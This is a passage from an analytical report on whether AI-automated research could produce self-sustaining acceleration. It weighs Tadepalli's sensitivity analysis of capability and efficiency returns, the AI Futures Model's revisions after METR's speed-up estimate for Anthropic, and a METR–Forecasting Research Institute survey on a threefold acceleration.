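| Software's share of horizon growth (s) | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | 1.07 | 2.3 to 5.4 |
| Thinning of long tasks (k) | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | 1.07 | 1.4 to 4.9 |
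| Substitution between tasks (σ) | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | 1.07 | 1.3 to 7.9 |

r_C falls below 1 only if at least two inputs are unfavourable together. Nobody has estimated σ for research tasks, but r_C is still 1.3 when σ is zero, the strictest value. If k is also 0.52, r_C falls to about 0.5. The efficiency returns start so close to 1 that a modest change in either of their two inputs reverses the verdict.

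When Tadepalli varies all six inputs together, he gets the following results.

| | Baseline | Median draw | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns (r_E) | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns (r_C) | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

The median for r_C is well below its baseline because the baseline values of k and σ lie towards the favourable ends of their ranges. Capability and efficiency both improve fast enough in 49 per cent of the draws. In 37 per cent, capability does but efficiency doesn't. The reverse happens in 7 per cent, and neither improves fast enough in the remaining 7 per cent. Efficiency is the lower of the two returns in 80 per cent of the draws, and Tadepalli considers this result firmer than the 49 per cent figure.

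He also calculates how much of the uncertainty about the verdict would disappear if researchers learned one input exactly. Learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent, learning the growth of research staff 11 per cent, and learning any other input 2 per cent or less. None of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress accelerate, compared with 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth. Learning the other five inputs together would remove 24 per cent of the uncertainty. The remaining 31 per cent comes from how efficiency progress combines with those inputs, since a middling rate is enough for acceleration if staff has grown slowly but too little if it has grown quickly.

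A better estimate of how fast the time horizon is growing would hardly change the verdict, because in this model the capability condition usually holds by a wide margin. The growth rate does greatly affect when AI could automate research.

### Why 49 per cent is not the chance of an explosion

The percentage depends on where Tadepalli centred his ranges. The table below shows approximate results for other central values of efficiency progress, with its spread and the ranges for the other inputs unchanged.

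| Changed assumption | Efficiency condition met | Both conditions met |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 49% |
| Efficiency grows 1.84-fold a year, leaving out gains from larger scale | 21% | 19% |
| Efficiency grows threefold a year | 71% | 61% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year, Ho's best guess for training | 99% | 84% |
| Research effort grows by 1.15 log points a year, counting experiment compute | 29% | 21% |

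Each of these values has some support in the published evidence, so the share could reasonably have been anywhere from about a fifth to more than four fifths. A share near one half mainly reflects a central estimate of r_E near 1.

Tadepalli also draws the inputs independently, although some of them should move together. For example, faster staff growth ought to produce faster efficiency progress, which would make extreme values of r_E rarer. Links between the two conditions matter less, because if 56 per cent of the draws meet one and 85 per cent meet the other, between 41 and 56 per cent must meet both.

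Constant elasticities are a stronger assumption. In the model, each doubling of the horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining work for ever, and software has no ceiling. The conditions describe what happens as AI technology improves without limit, so in every draw that meets both, the technology becomes infinite in finite time. They give little information about the next few years. In many of the 37 per cent of draws that fail only the efficiency condition, progress could still accelerate for a while, as long as AI labour is plentiful and the tasks only humans can do are the bottleneck.

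The growth rates also describe research done mostly by people, and they may not hold when AI does most of it on a fixed stock of chips.

Leaving out compute for experiments and training could matter more than any of the six inputs. Suppose labour and experiment compute contribute equally to research, as Cotra assumes, and experiment compute has been growing by 1.3 log points a year. Past research effort then grew by 1.08 log points a year, and if the chips are fixed, only half of the feedback remains. For progress to accelerate, efficiency would have to grow by more than 2.16 log points a year, or nearly ninefold. Only about 2 per cent of Tadepalli's draws are that high. If better algorithms also make useful experiments cheaper, as Davidson argues they might, the requirement falls to 1.08 log points, and about a third of the draws meet it.

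Other omissions make the estimate too low. If AI came to do every research task, the capability condition would no longer apply, leaving only the efficiency condition, which 56 per cent of the draws meet. The model also treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as merely more efficient at that task, so it can't represent an explosion driven by superhuman judgement.

Forethought's simulation, which does account for fixed experiment compute, gave a similar figure, a nearly 60 per cent chance that progress accelerates just after full automation. The two results don't confirm each other, because Forethought started from a higher estimate of r and then reduced it for fixed compute, while Tadepalli started from a lower estimate, didn't reduce it, and added a second condition.

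### Errors in the model itself

Drawing inputs at random can cover mistakes about their values, but not mistakes in the equations that connect them. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) shows how large the mistakes in the equations can be. It replaced the model behind *AI 2027* in December 2025 and simulates progress to an *automated coder* and then to superintelligence. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

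The redesign moved the forecast for full coding automation about three to five years later, roughly as much as the entire 4.3-year spread in the calculated dates for AI reaching different possible thresholds. A large part of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before full automation. The forecasters then revised the model or their conclusions three more times within a year.

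| Date | Main change | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | New model, with less help from AI before full automation | Automated coder 3 to 5 years later |
| April 2026 | METR's updated task suite and results for newer models | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Coders' reported uplift and company revenue added as ways to locate the automated coder | Slightly earlier |
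| November 2026 | METR's assessment of Anthropic | All the authors expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also changed some of the forecasters' own estimates, so new data explain only part of the move in April.

Soon after the redesign, one of the forecasters at the AI Futures Project wrote that he was eager for real data on how much AI was speeding up research, so that the team could adjust the model's parameters if its predictions were too far off. METR supplied such data in November, and they differed greatly from the predictions. Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up, which was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even in their most aggressive August forecast, its probability was under 4 per cent. The assumption that the forecasters had toned down in December was therefore closer to METR's estimate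 than its replacement was.

The updated forecast keeps the same model and parameter ranges but discards every run that did not match the 1.7 figure. Its median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. This is earlier than the straight-line dates, partly because the remaining runs include further automation and start from a higher level of research taste. In the median case, AI's taste already matched that of a typical human researcher at the company in September 2026.

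Adding a second requirement, that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May, makes the forecast dates noticeably later. Runs that match only the November figure tend to start lower in May and rise faster, so they keep rising faster afterwards.

Filtering works well if the model is right and only its parameters are uncertain. But the remaining runs use parameter values that the model's authors had considered very unlikely, which is also a reason to doubt the equations. Suppose a forecaster was 80 per cent sure of the model, which gave the speed-up a 4 per cent chance, and put the other 20 per cent on a rival model that gave it a 20 per cent chance. After seeing the speed-up, the forecaster should be only 44 per cent sure of the original model. Discarding runs doesn't make this correction, because every remaining run uses the same equations.

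The filter also treats an uncertain measurement as exact. An overall speed-up of 1.3 would not have surprised METR. If AI caused 80 per cent of that, it would have contributed a factor of about 1.24, and there would be much less reason to move the dates.

Even an exact figure would constrain only a combination of assumptions. Davidson divides the feedback loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. If progress has sped up, at least one link must be stronger than expected, unless hiring or experiment compute also grew faster. The less of the speed-up we attribute to AI labour, the more we should raise our estimate of what each unit of research effort achieves.

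In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli argues that experiment compute did grow faster. In Greenblatt's model, experiment compute at twice its trend level would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24, even with no more help from AI. Tadepalli had first explained METR's result by assuming that AI made each researcher seven times as fast. He calculates that Anthropic would then rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers, or 91 per cent of its experiment compute, than give up frontier AI, and he doubts that its staff would agree. He adds that Google DeepMind has largely caught up with its rivals' public models, although its reported research automation looks more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. This evidence is weak because the gap between the companies' internal models may still be large, but a model filtered to match one company can't take it into account.

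His other objection is to the dates predicted for what follows a superhuman AI researcher. The AI Futures Model assumes that getting from there to AI that outperforms experts in nearly every field takes more of the same research. If that step requires slowly collecting data from other fields, METR's findings about AI research are no reason to expect it sooner. This objection matters for self-sustaining acceleration only if AI needs those wider abilities to keep improving AI.

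### The forecast of a threefold acceleration

*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports a small survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, which provides a check that doesn't depend on any one model. The respondents were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records on general forecasting questions. They estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. This would be a threefold acceleration lasting two years. The median estimate was 20 per cent among the experts and 8 per cent among the superforecasters.

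Both the superforecasters and the experts thought a large acceleration in physical compute unlikely, and thought improvements after the main training stage were the most likely to speed up. When METR asked them to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, their forecasts nearly converged, with the superforecasters' median rising to 18 per cent and the experts' to 20.5. Their forecasts changed little when they assumed success on day-long research tasks, because many participants already expected it by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the surveyed experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

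The medians are fragile because there were so few participants and their answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude. The experts also generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, so some may have been forecasting a more dramatic event than the definition required.

METR's estimate for Anthropic doesn't meet that definition. It describes a doubling at one company over one year, measured on an index of mostly well-defined tasks, whereas the survey question relied on a hypothetical panel's judgement of the models' economic value. The estimate also uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline instead of 2018 to 2024. If progress was already faster in that later period, today's pace is more than twice that of 2018 to 2024.

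If the two baselines are equivalent, Anthropic made two years' worth of progress between October 2025 and October 2026. It would need another four years' worth by October 2027 to achieve a threefold acceleration, or six years' worth of progress in two years. It could also get there more gradually. If its pace increased by about 30 per cent a year, it would average three times the baseline between October 2026 and October 2028. If its pace stayed at double the baseline, the threefold acceleration would never happen.

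The 2025 forecasts are therefore still unresolved, but 8 per cent now looks low. A year after the survey, one leading company had probably gone much of the way to a threefold pace, though not for long enough. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts of AI with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but were also too cautious, as was Todd. Only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. This record is a reason to give the experts' 20 per cent more weight than the superforecasters' 8. But it concerns how fast AI improved, and people can underestimate that for years without any self-sustaining acceleration.
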